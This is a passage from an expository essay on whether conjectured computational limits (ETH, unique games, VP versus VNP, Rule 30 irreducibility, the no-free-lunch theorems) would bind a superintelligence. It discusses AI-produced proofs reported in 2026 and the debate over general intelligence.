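These algorithms are not practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its fastest version tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and made improvements that lowered this crossover to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). For formulas with one clause per variable, the crossover fell from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰ within days of Anthropic's release. But Majdoddin also proved, using a simplified measure of computational work, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰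 variables, so a usable version would need a new idea as well as better constants.

The result gives no faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum (finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total). Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A simple translation of a 30-city tour uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position, 900 in all. Even a 3-SAT solver that took only 2^(0.1n) steps on n variables would then need 2⁹⁰ steps, while the best method with a guarantee for every input takes roughly 2³⁰.

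Less wasteful translations can fail too. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must form one connected piece of a network. A natural translation uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the new algorithm's saving.

Most of the limits that theorists derived from ETH also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis, which implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other power of n below 1 as the exponent. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n / √log n eventually outgrows n^0.99. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through every junction of a flat road map takes time exponential in √n, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

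One of the barriers that fell was for cluster editing, the task of turning a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other by adding or deleting at most k links. ETH had implied that the running time must grow exponentially with k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows subexponentially with k. Other limits derived from ETH may still be true, since a false premise doesn't make the conclusion false.

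### Unique games and the limits of approximation

The unique games theorem shows that for many problems, even approximating the solution beyond a known accuracy is NP-hard. This makes it the strongest theoretical answer to the common objection that a good approximation is enough when a problem is hard to solve exactly.

A unique game is like a set of clocks with rules that each fix the difference between two clocks, such as "B is three hours ahead of A". Setting one clock determines every clock linked to it, so if all the rules are compatible, a solution is easy to find by trying each hour on one clock. The problem becomes difficult when some rules conflict. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, if the clocks have enough hours, it is NP-hard to tell a set in which 99 percent of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1 percent can. His conjecture also covers any pair of percentages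 closer to 100 and 0.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, as one of 372 mathematical results. The proof has a Lean certificate. Dor Minzer, an expert on the problem at MIT, had heard rumours of it in September, and three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's paper almost unreadable without help from an AI. She also says that it proves the main applications directly, without going through unique games. One of these concerns Max-Cut, the problem of splitting people between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated.

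Placing people one at a time guarantees only half of the optimum, but Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better polynomial-time method in the 1990s. It gives each person an arrow from the centre of a many-dimensional sphere and chooses directions that put enemies as far apart as possible, which is easy to compute. It then cuts the sphere in half at random, putting people whose arrows fall in one half in one room and everyone else in the other.

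If two enemies' arrows are at an angle θ, a random cut separates them with probability θ/180°, and the pair adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total score. The probability is always at least 0.878 times the amount added, and the ratio is lowest at about 134°. A real split corresponds to arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions, so the best arrangement of arrows scores at least as high as the best split. The method therefore separates, on average, at least 87.8 percent as many enemy pairs as the best split does.

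With five people in a ring, each hostile to both neighbours, the best arrangement of arrows places neighbours 144° apart. Its score is 5 × 0.905, or about 4.5. A random cut separates 5 × 0.8 = 4 hostile pairs on average, which is also the most that any split can separate.

Theorists had already proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the optimum, or about 94.1 percent, is NP-hard. For guarantees between 87.8 and 94.1 percent, the evidence of hardness rested on Khot's conjecture. The threshold of about 87.8 percent is now a theorem. If the best split separates 1,000 pairs, the arrow method guarantees separating about 878. A fast method that guaranteed 890 out of 1,000 on every input would prove that P = NP.

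Genewein and colleagues suspected that for many problems nobody can say in advance how good an approximation can be, but mathematicians now can for this family of problems. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and real groups of people may not be among the hard cases. A heuristic may find a split that separates 99 percent as many pairs as the arrow score. No split can beat that score, so this one is provably within about 1 percent of the optimum. The theorem mainly limits a superintelligence that must guarantee a near-optimal result on any input, including one that an opponent has chosen.

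### VP, VNP and the status of P versus NP

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities with similar formulas. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger square table, each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

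The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. A 30 × 30 table has about 2.7 × 10³² products, yet the elimination method taught in school finds its determinant in roughly 10,000 steps. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n × n table. The permanent is useful for counting assignments. If a table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

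VP contains the polynomials that a program can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains certain sums of exponentially many such polynomials, including the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and Aaronson reports a slightly weaker bound from OpenAI, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but with c set to 1, Anthropic's exceeds n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of operations actually needed could be anywhere between that bound and 2ⁿ.

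The proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs may be able to do much more than add and multiply. Fortnow gives an example on the blog Computational Complexity. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic calculation ever gives anything but zero is easy, because a calculation that isn't always zero will almost never give zero on random numbers. A technique that proves limits on algebraic calculations may therefore fail for ordinary programs.

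Experts disagree about how soon a proof that P ≠ NP might come. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent when ETH fell, and raised it to 96 percent after the proof about the permanent. On 25 November he wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but argues on the blog Computational Complexity that a proof would have to show that every possible efficient program fails, including every neural network with every setting of its weights. He points out that nobody can explain why neural networks work as well as they do. A commenter there objects that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that few people would confidently predict what mathematicians will fail to prove in centuries.

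Fortnow's doubt is about methods, and he is right that the 2026 proofs haven't supplied one. But that year's results make it hard to trust anyone's sense of which problems are out of reach. A proof that P ≠ NP would change little for a superintelligence, because most people already plan as if it were true, but a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would change a great deal. Fortnow also points out that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use.

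### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Cryptography needs more than P ≠ NP, which could be true even if every cipher in use were breakable. A cipher is secure only if the particular problem it relies on is hard for almost all randomly chosen keys, at the key size people use.

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models from the two companies had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, but both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that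 the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the discovery doesn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

How much such a weakness matters depends on how much work it saves an attacker. Suppose an attack on a cipher should take 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker has a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second. A flaw that cuts the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps still leaves about 40,000 years of computing, while one that cuts it to 2⁶⁰ leaves about one second. Since the companies withheld the details, outsiders can't tell where the new findings fall between these extremes. Even if an attack is too slow today, an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages and read them once the attack improves.

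### What a fallen barrier changes

After 2026, it is harder to argue that conjectured limits will bind a superintelligence. Much of the evidence for those limits is that clever people have tried and failed to get past them. That is weak evidence about a reasoner far better than people, and for ETH it proved misleading. The evidence for P ≠ NP is stronger, because so many different problems would become easy at once if it were false, and Aaronson's confidence in it barely moved. Still, bounds that depend on ETH or on the security of a cipher were never as firm as the proven results for planning with several agents or for programs that may run for ever.

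However, breaking a theoretical barrier may not make computation noticeably faster. Aaronson's list of OpenAI's results includes a method for multiplying whole numbers in less than n log n time, a barrier that had stood for decades. The new running time is about n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For numbers a million binary digits long, and ignoring constants, that saves about three parts in ten trillion. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, sees a wider pattern of theorists continuing to solve puzzles about efficiency after losing sight of the practical problem that prompted them. When Jack Edmonds wrote about efficient algorithms in 1965, he started from the dictionary definition of "efficient", which was "adequate in operation or performance".

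ETH concerned inputs of unlimited size, so refuting it did not change any practical solver. Cryptography works at fixed sizes, where a large enough reduction in work can make an infeasible attack practical. Adams's proposal to constrain AI with computationally hard problems would also need those problems to be hard at a chosen size. They would have to withstand the system most likely to find a flaw in them, and the designers would have no proof that they could.

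## Rule 30 and systems that may have no predictive shortcut

Stephen Wolfram argued in 1985, and at length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace running them step by step. Like P ≠ NP, this is still a conjecture. His best-known example is Rule 30.

### Running Rule 30 by hand

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change colour at the same moment, each according to the colours around it. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, the grid is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a next colour to each of the eight possible colourings of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

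Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. The table starts from one black cell and uses 1 for black and 0 for white. All cells not shown are white.

| Row | Cells | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 | 1 |
| 3 | 11001 | 0 |
| 4 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 5 | 110010001 | 1 |

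For example, the middle cell of row 2 and its left neighbour are both black, so the middle cell of row 3 is white. As the pattern grows, its left side settles into stripes, but the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram's company used Rule 30 for many years to generate random numbers in its software.

Some other rules have a shortcut. Rule 150 makes a cell black when an odd number of the three cells above it are black. The cell beside the centre in row n is black if n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. In binary, a million ends in six zeros, so that cell is white in row 1,000,000. Running the rule that far would take about 10¹² cell updates. Written as algebra, Rule 30 has only one more term than Rule 150, but nobody has found a comparable formula for its centre column.

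### The three prize questions

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* (Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler), an independent website about the problem.

| Question | Evidence | What mathematicians have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Does the column never start to repeat? | No repetition in the first billion cells | It never settles on one colour |
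| Are black and white equally common in the long run? | 50.0025 percent of the first billion cells are black | Nothing about the long run |
| Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps? | Nobody has found a faster method | Nothing close to n steps |

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that a cell's present colour, its next colour and its right neighbour's present colour determine its left neighbour's present colour, so two adjacent columns determine every column to their left. If both repeated every p rows from some row onwards, every column to their left would do the same. But a column far enough to the left is still white for a whole period after that row, so it would have to stay white for ever, which is impossible because the pattern's black left edge eventually reaches it. The argument extends to columns further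 apart, but not to a single column.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out the simplest way for a single column to repeat, which is to stay one colour. A column that stayed white would need black cells infinitely far to its left, which a pattern grown from one cell never has. A column that stayed black would force the column on its left to stay white, which is impossible for the same reason. Every longer period remains an open question, including alternation between black and white.

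The colour counts look like those of a fair coin. Black leads by 50,076 after a billion cells, and a typical lead in a billion fair tosses is about 32,000. It is easy to prove that the colours come out equally often if the starting row is random, but Wolfram points out that this proof doesn't apply when the starting row has only one black cell.

The third question is the closest to irreducibility, though a "yes" would still leave room for a very large shortcut. Running the rule to row n takes about n² cell updates. At a billion operations per second, reaching the billionth cell this way would take about 32 years, while a method that needed only n operations would take one second. Wolfram calls the choice of n as the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and he expects that someone could get below n².

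Parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. The diagonals parallel to the right edge all repeat, so cells near that edge are easy to predict far ahead. This doesn't help predict the centre column, because its nth cell lies on the nth diagonal and the periods grow quickly. The 54th diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 rows. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) reports similar growth in formulas that describe the diagonals, from 105 terms for the 20th to 64,939 for the 44th, though some other kind of formula might stay short.

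Wolfram has also tried neural networks and many statistical tests on the column without finding any regularity. He says only that he strongly suspects Rule 30 is irreducible. As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the evidence is that people have looked for a faster method and failed.

### What theorists have proved about irreducible systems

Proving that a system is irreducible requires an exact definition of irreducibility. A definition that required every prediction method to pass through the system's actual states would be too strict. A program that stored each row of Rule 30 with black and white swapped would never produce the real rows, but it would not be a shortcut.

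Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, allow for such disguises. They call a system irreducible if any program that can compute its nth state, for every n, must produce intermediate results that closely track the earlier states in order. A second, fixed program must be able to turn each intermediate result into the corresponding state, in a time that becomes negligible compared with the average time the best simulation takes per step. They prove that no program for such a system can be faster than the best simulation by more than a constant factor.

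They couldn't prove that any particular system meets this definition. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal, but the powers of 2 seem to fail. You can get from 2 to 2¹⁰²⁴ by squaring ten times, which skips most of the powers in between, and with a fast multiplication method this takes far less work than listing them all. The nth digit of π can also be computed without all the earlier ones, by a method Simon Plouffe found in 1995. Until the 1990s people had assumed this was impossible. According to Wolfram, though, the method still takes at least about n steps, so skipping the earlier states doesn't always save much time.

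Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in about n² (log n)² steps but not in n². The proof uses a program that reads the code of another program, runs it for n² steps and gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within n² steps can solve the same problem, because the two programs give different answers when the input is the faster program's code. However, these problems are artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a given natural system is one of the hard cases.

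Theorists know more about Rule 110, which turns a white cell black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives an explicit procedure for translating a program and its data into a starting row, which has a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side. No method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, so no method can answer every question about what Rule 110 will do over unlimited time.

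Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete, so it is at least as hard to speed up with parallel processors as any other problem in P. Most theorists believe that parallel processors can't drastically speed up every problem in P. If they are right, no parallel algorithm can predict t steps of Rule 110 in time that grows only as a power of log t, even if the number of processors grows as a power of t.

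P-completeness leaves room for smaller savings. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies simple models of a fluid as particles hopping on a grid, and its hardness result does not rule out predicting t steps in about √t parallel steps, or a million steps in about a thousand. P-completeness also describes only how hard the worst starting rows are to predict. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal, and even a proof would not show how hard it is to predict the pattern that grows from one black cell.

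Undecidability also occurs outside grids of cells. Cristopher Moore proved in 1990 that a single moving point can imitate any computer. The digits of one coordinate record the computer's memory to the left of the current position, and the digits of the other record the memory to the right. Simple stretching and squeezing of the plane shifts a digit from one coordinate to the other, which is equivalent to moving one place along the memory. The point enters a certain region if and only if the program stops, so no general method can determine whether the point will get there, even when its starting position is known exactly. However, the construction relies on infinitely many exact digits, and small disturbances in a real system would soon corrupt the distant ones.

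### Predicting the large scale without the detail

Forecasters rarely need the state of every cell. In experiments published in 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for simpler large-scale descriptions of all 256 elementary rules. Their first paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, describes the method. They group the cells into blocks of N, give each possible block a colour, and look for a new rule that governs the block colours. For any starting row, running the old rule for N steps and then colouring the blocks must give exactly the same result as colouring the blocks first and running the new rule for one step.

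Rule 146, which produces a complex and seemingly random pattern, shows how this can work. Each block of three cells counts as black only if all three are black. Rule 146 produces three black cells in a row only beneath five black cells in a row. A black block therefore requires nine black cells in a row three steps earlier, which means that the block and both its neighbours were black. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, which keeps a cell black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 predicts that a solid stretch of 300 black cells surrounded by white shrinks from both ends and disappears after 150 steps.

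All the detail outside the solid blocks is lost. Two starting rows can give the same block colours even as their fine patterns differ more and more widely. The loss doesn't matter for some purposes, such as tracking traffic jams. Rule 184 models traffic, with each black cell as a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Blocks of two cells, coloured by whether they hold zero, one or two cars, follow their own rule, which tracks jams without recording exactly where each car is.

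Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended this search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. They found 56 new coarse descriptions, but none for those 16 rules.

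The figure of 240 makes large-scale prediction look easier than it is, because some of the descriptions contain almost no information. Rule 110 can never produce the five cells 01010, so one valid description colours that block black and all other blocks white. It correctly predicts that every block will be white after the start, but this means only that 01010 won't reappear. The longer study, Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, also gives a far more detailed description of Rule 110, but that one merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks and so simplifies the system very little.

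The search was also stricter than most forecasting because it required a coarse description to match Rule 30 exactly for every starting row. No such description is known, but a forecaster can still predict that a random row of a million cells will remain about half black after a thousand steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because the large-scale behaviour may be simple even when the details are not. They also found that only some ways of colouring the blocks give a rule that works, so a forecaster can't choose the coarse description freely. Pressure and temperature are enough to predict much of what a gas will do, but a forecaster trying to prevent a disaster that depends on one small detail may not see it in any large-scale description that can be run ahead of events.

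### Wolfram's argument about AI

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram's answer to whether AI could eventually answer every scientific question is "inevitably and firmly no". He relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which the computations of natural systems, brains and AIs have the same maximum sophistication. He argues that an AI would have to be "infinitely smarter" than a system to work out its future all at once. But he adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are aspects that can be predicted with little work. In his view, science has mostly advanced by finding such pockets, and he expects AI to help find more.

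Wolfram tested neural networks on two prediction tasks. In one, a small network learned part of a smooth curve, like the motion of a weight on a spring. It reproduced that part well but failed to continue the curve, even with more training and a larger network. He grants that a network trained on many kinds of curve would surely succeed. In the other task, a network with about 800,000 parameters was trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide and had to continue the pattern for 64 steps. It predicted the simple regions correctly but got the complicated ones only roughly right.

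Small networks didn't find a shortcut in these tests, which is weak evidence that none exists. We also can't infer much from them about an AI that can write and run programs. Wolfram notes that such an AI could predict everything correctly by running the cellular automaton, though this would take a lot of computation.

The principle is a hypothesis, and even if it is true, equally sophisticated systems can run at different speeds. An old laptop and a modern data centre can run the same programs, but the data centre finishes much sooner. Irreducibility rules out skipping steps, but a faster machine can still compute every step before the system reaches it. Suppose a row of street lamps followed Rule 30 and changed once a second. A computer that makes a billion cell updates per second could calculate a year of the display in about 12 days, even if Rule 30 is perfectly irreducible.

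A predictor can't simulate a system ahead of time when the system has too many parts or changes too quickly. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each colliding billions of times a second, and no computer could follow them all in real time. The same limit applies when the system is itself a computer as fast as the predictor's. If two equally fast superintelligences compete and one runs an irreducible program, the other can't simulate that program ahead of time.

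Researchers have rarely shown that a real process is irreducible. Wolfram suspects that the motion of three bodies under gravity is, for example, because nobody has found a general formula for it. He admits that lower limits on computation are very hard to prove, and that most of the known ones are little more than the time needed to read the input. For the billionth cell of Rule 30, reading the input takes about 30 steps, while a direct run takes 10¹⁸ updates. A superintelligence might find a large shortcut that takes some number of steps between those two.

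### Whether an agent can know how far ahead it can predict

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a claim about self-knowledge. In some systems small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts with error ε exceeds a tolerance δ after roughly

T = (1/λ) ln(δ / Cε),

where λ is the rate of growth and C is a constant. If errors grow at a rate of 1 per day, C is 1 and the tolerance is a thousand times the starting error, the forecast lasts about seven days. Ganguly argues that no consistent reasoning system can compute its own maximum horizon for every environment of this kind, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

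Ganguly only sketches a proof and omits the crucial step. To show that a task is as hard as the halting problem, one must turn every program into a case of the task whose solution reveals whether the program stops. Ganguly asserts the link without constructing these cases. The argument also conflicts with the paper's formula. The halting problem is unsolvable because a program may run forever, but here the error is certain to exceed the tolerance by about time T, so an agent that knows the environment's rule and the constants has only a finite stretch of time to check. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but such a system can still prove that a particular forecast is accurate for a week.

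A similar claim does hold for systems like Moore's, where errors need not grow. A forecast that the moving point will never enter a certain region stays correct forever if the imitated program never stops, and fails when the program stops if it does. No general method can tell which will happen, so none can compute how long such forecasts stay correct. This would seldom trouble a planner, who needs to know only that a forecast will hold for long enough. If the imitated program runs for 1,000 steps without stopping, the forecast is correct for at least that long.

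## The no-free-lunch theorems and the dispute over general intelligence

Rule 30 is hard to predict even for someone who knows the rule, whereas a learner sees some outcomes and has to guess the rest without knowing the rule. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no way of guessing is better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible rule. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. Several well-known AI researchers have since cited these theorems as proof that general intelligence can't exist.

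### What the theorems state

Let f be an unknown function that gives each point of a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. A learner sees the values at some points, called the training data d, and predicts the others. Only errors at unseen points count, since anyone can memorise the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result for any two learners A and B roughly as

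E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B), if P(f) = 1/|Y|^|X| for every f.

The left side is A's expected error given d. The condition on the right is the averaging assumption that all |Y|^|X| possible functions are equally likely, however erratic.

In the search version, a searcher tries points one at a time and looks for a good value. For any two methods a and b that never try a point twice, any number of tries m and any score k,

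Σ_f δ(k, c(V(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(V(f, m, b))).

Here V is the list of values found, c turns that list into a score, and δ is 1 if the score equals k and 0 otherwise. Both methods therefore reach the score k on the same number of functions. Igel and Toussaint point out in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the sum gives every function equal weight. If one of a million points is the best, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average to find it.

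The search theorem covers only algorithms whose sole information about f comes from the points they try. A program such as Concorde also has the distances between cities, which it can use to rule out tours without trying them.

### All eight functions on three points

Eight functions assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. In the table, a learner has seen f(1) and f(2) and must predict f(3). The last column is for a second version of the example.

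| f(1), f(2), f(3) | Repeat f(2) | Reverse f(2) | Always say 0 | Unequal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | right | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right | right | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | right | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong | 0.05 |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | right | 0.05 |
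| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.35 |

Suppose the learner has seen the values 1 and 1. Only the last two functions fit, and they disagree about f(3). If they are equally likely, either guess is right half the time. The same is true of the other three pairs. A predictor consists of one guess for each of the four pairs, so there are 16 predictors, and each is right for exactly four of the eight functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same kind of counting.

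With the unequal probabilities in the last column, repeating f(2) is right 80 percent of the time, reversing it is right 20 percent of the time, and always predicting 0 is right 50 percent of the time. But if 001 and 110 had the two large probabilities instead, reversing would be right 80 percent of the time. So a learner needs to know which functions are more likely, not just that some are. Wolpert makes this point against critics who think it is enough to say that the real world isn't uniform.

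Wolpert also applies the theorem to cross-validation, in which researchers test several learning methods on data held back from training and choose the best. If all functions are equally likely, choosing the worst method works equally well. No scientist would do that, yet he says nobody has formalised the assumption that makes the usual practice better.

### The theorems as an argument against general intelligence

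François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorems in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly better than people could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, so that AI would soon be far ahead of people. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes his claim that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", which he said the theorem establishes. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only relative to a particular problem. In his example, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long.

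MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, replies that humans solve a much broader problem than octopuses do, which is why they could walk on the Moon. It illustrates degrees of generality with ways of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is accurate only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, learns the bias of any coin. If the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. Each predictor does well in more kinds of patterned world than the one before, so generality comes in degrees.

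The theorem can't support Chollet's conclusion, because by its measure humans and octopuses also do no better than random guessing. If it ruled out a machine with much broader abilities than people have, it would also rule out people having broader abilities than an octopus. MIRI quotes Aaronson, who called it "not a promising sign" when people cite the theorem to argue that AI is limited.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet granted that "every possible problem" means a uniform distribution, which doesn't fit the tasks that matter in our universe. His evidence that humans are specialised comes from how people perform on particular tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple heuristic at finding the longest route. They solve two-dimensional packing puzzles well but can hardly handle four-dimensional ones.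 This is better evidence than the theorem, but it shows only that people are narrow, and a machine need not share their weaknesses.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards has used the theorem more cautiously. He said in an interview that it rules out a system that is good at literally everything, but proves nothing about the set of tasks people care about. He still doubted that one system would predict protein folding, manage traffic and chat about a grandmother's visit. That forecast rested on the trained networks of the time rather than on the theorem, since they had transferred their skills well to related tasks but not to arbitrary ones.

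### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the dispute that followed.

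Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. By generality he meant that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and today's large AI models to be approximations of Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

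LeCun and three colleagues replied in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, and say that humans have neither that nor the ability Hassabis described. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but the same limit applies to any physical machine, and almost all of those functions have no pattern that anyone could learn.

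Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is also too strong. For any program that always outputs a prediction for the next entry of a yes-or-no sequence, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every entry wrong, however much data it receives. A predictor that reverses the first program's predictions gets every entry right. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) deals with results of this type, which show, without averaging over functions, that every learner fails at some task at which another succeeds. Such failures matter most when an opponent can run a copy of the predictor.

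Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. This argument about resources is separate from Wolpert and Macready's theorem, which doesn't involve energy. It also has a gap, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, because a general system could match the specialists by passing each task to a specialised part of itself.

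The paper proposes that the field aim for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any human task, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Most people would call that a superintelligence. The two sides therefore disagree less about what machines might eventually do than the exchange suggests, and much of the dispute is about the meaning of "general".

### Patternless functions and compressible data

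Critics of these arguments object mainly to the averaging assumption, which gives nearly all the weight to functions without any pattern. Lack of pattern can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself. Most strings are like the coin tosses because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are fewer than 2^(n−19) programs of at most n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 strings of n bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more.

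Real data are very different from randomly labelled data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and tables. If a network predicts most labels correctly, storing the network and corrections to its errors takes less space than storing every label. This would almost never work for a labelling picked at random from all possible ones.

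The team also found that networks are biased toward simple patterns, even outside the field they were built for. The team turned tables about subjects such as flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though the tables have no visual structure. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, produced simple sequences more often than complicated ones.

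Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can work in many fields, and that the theorems are no argument against automating science. Wolpert objected that earlier replies of this type assume short programs are likelier and then find that some learners do better, which the theorems allow. He is right about the logic, but Goldblum and colleagues measured the simplicity of real data instead of just assuming it, and that is enough to defeat the argument that the theorems mean AI must be weak.

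### When search methods really do tie

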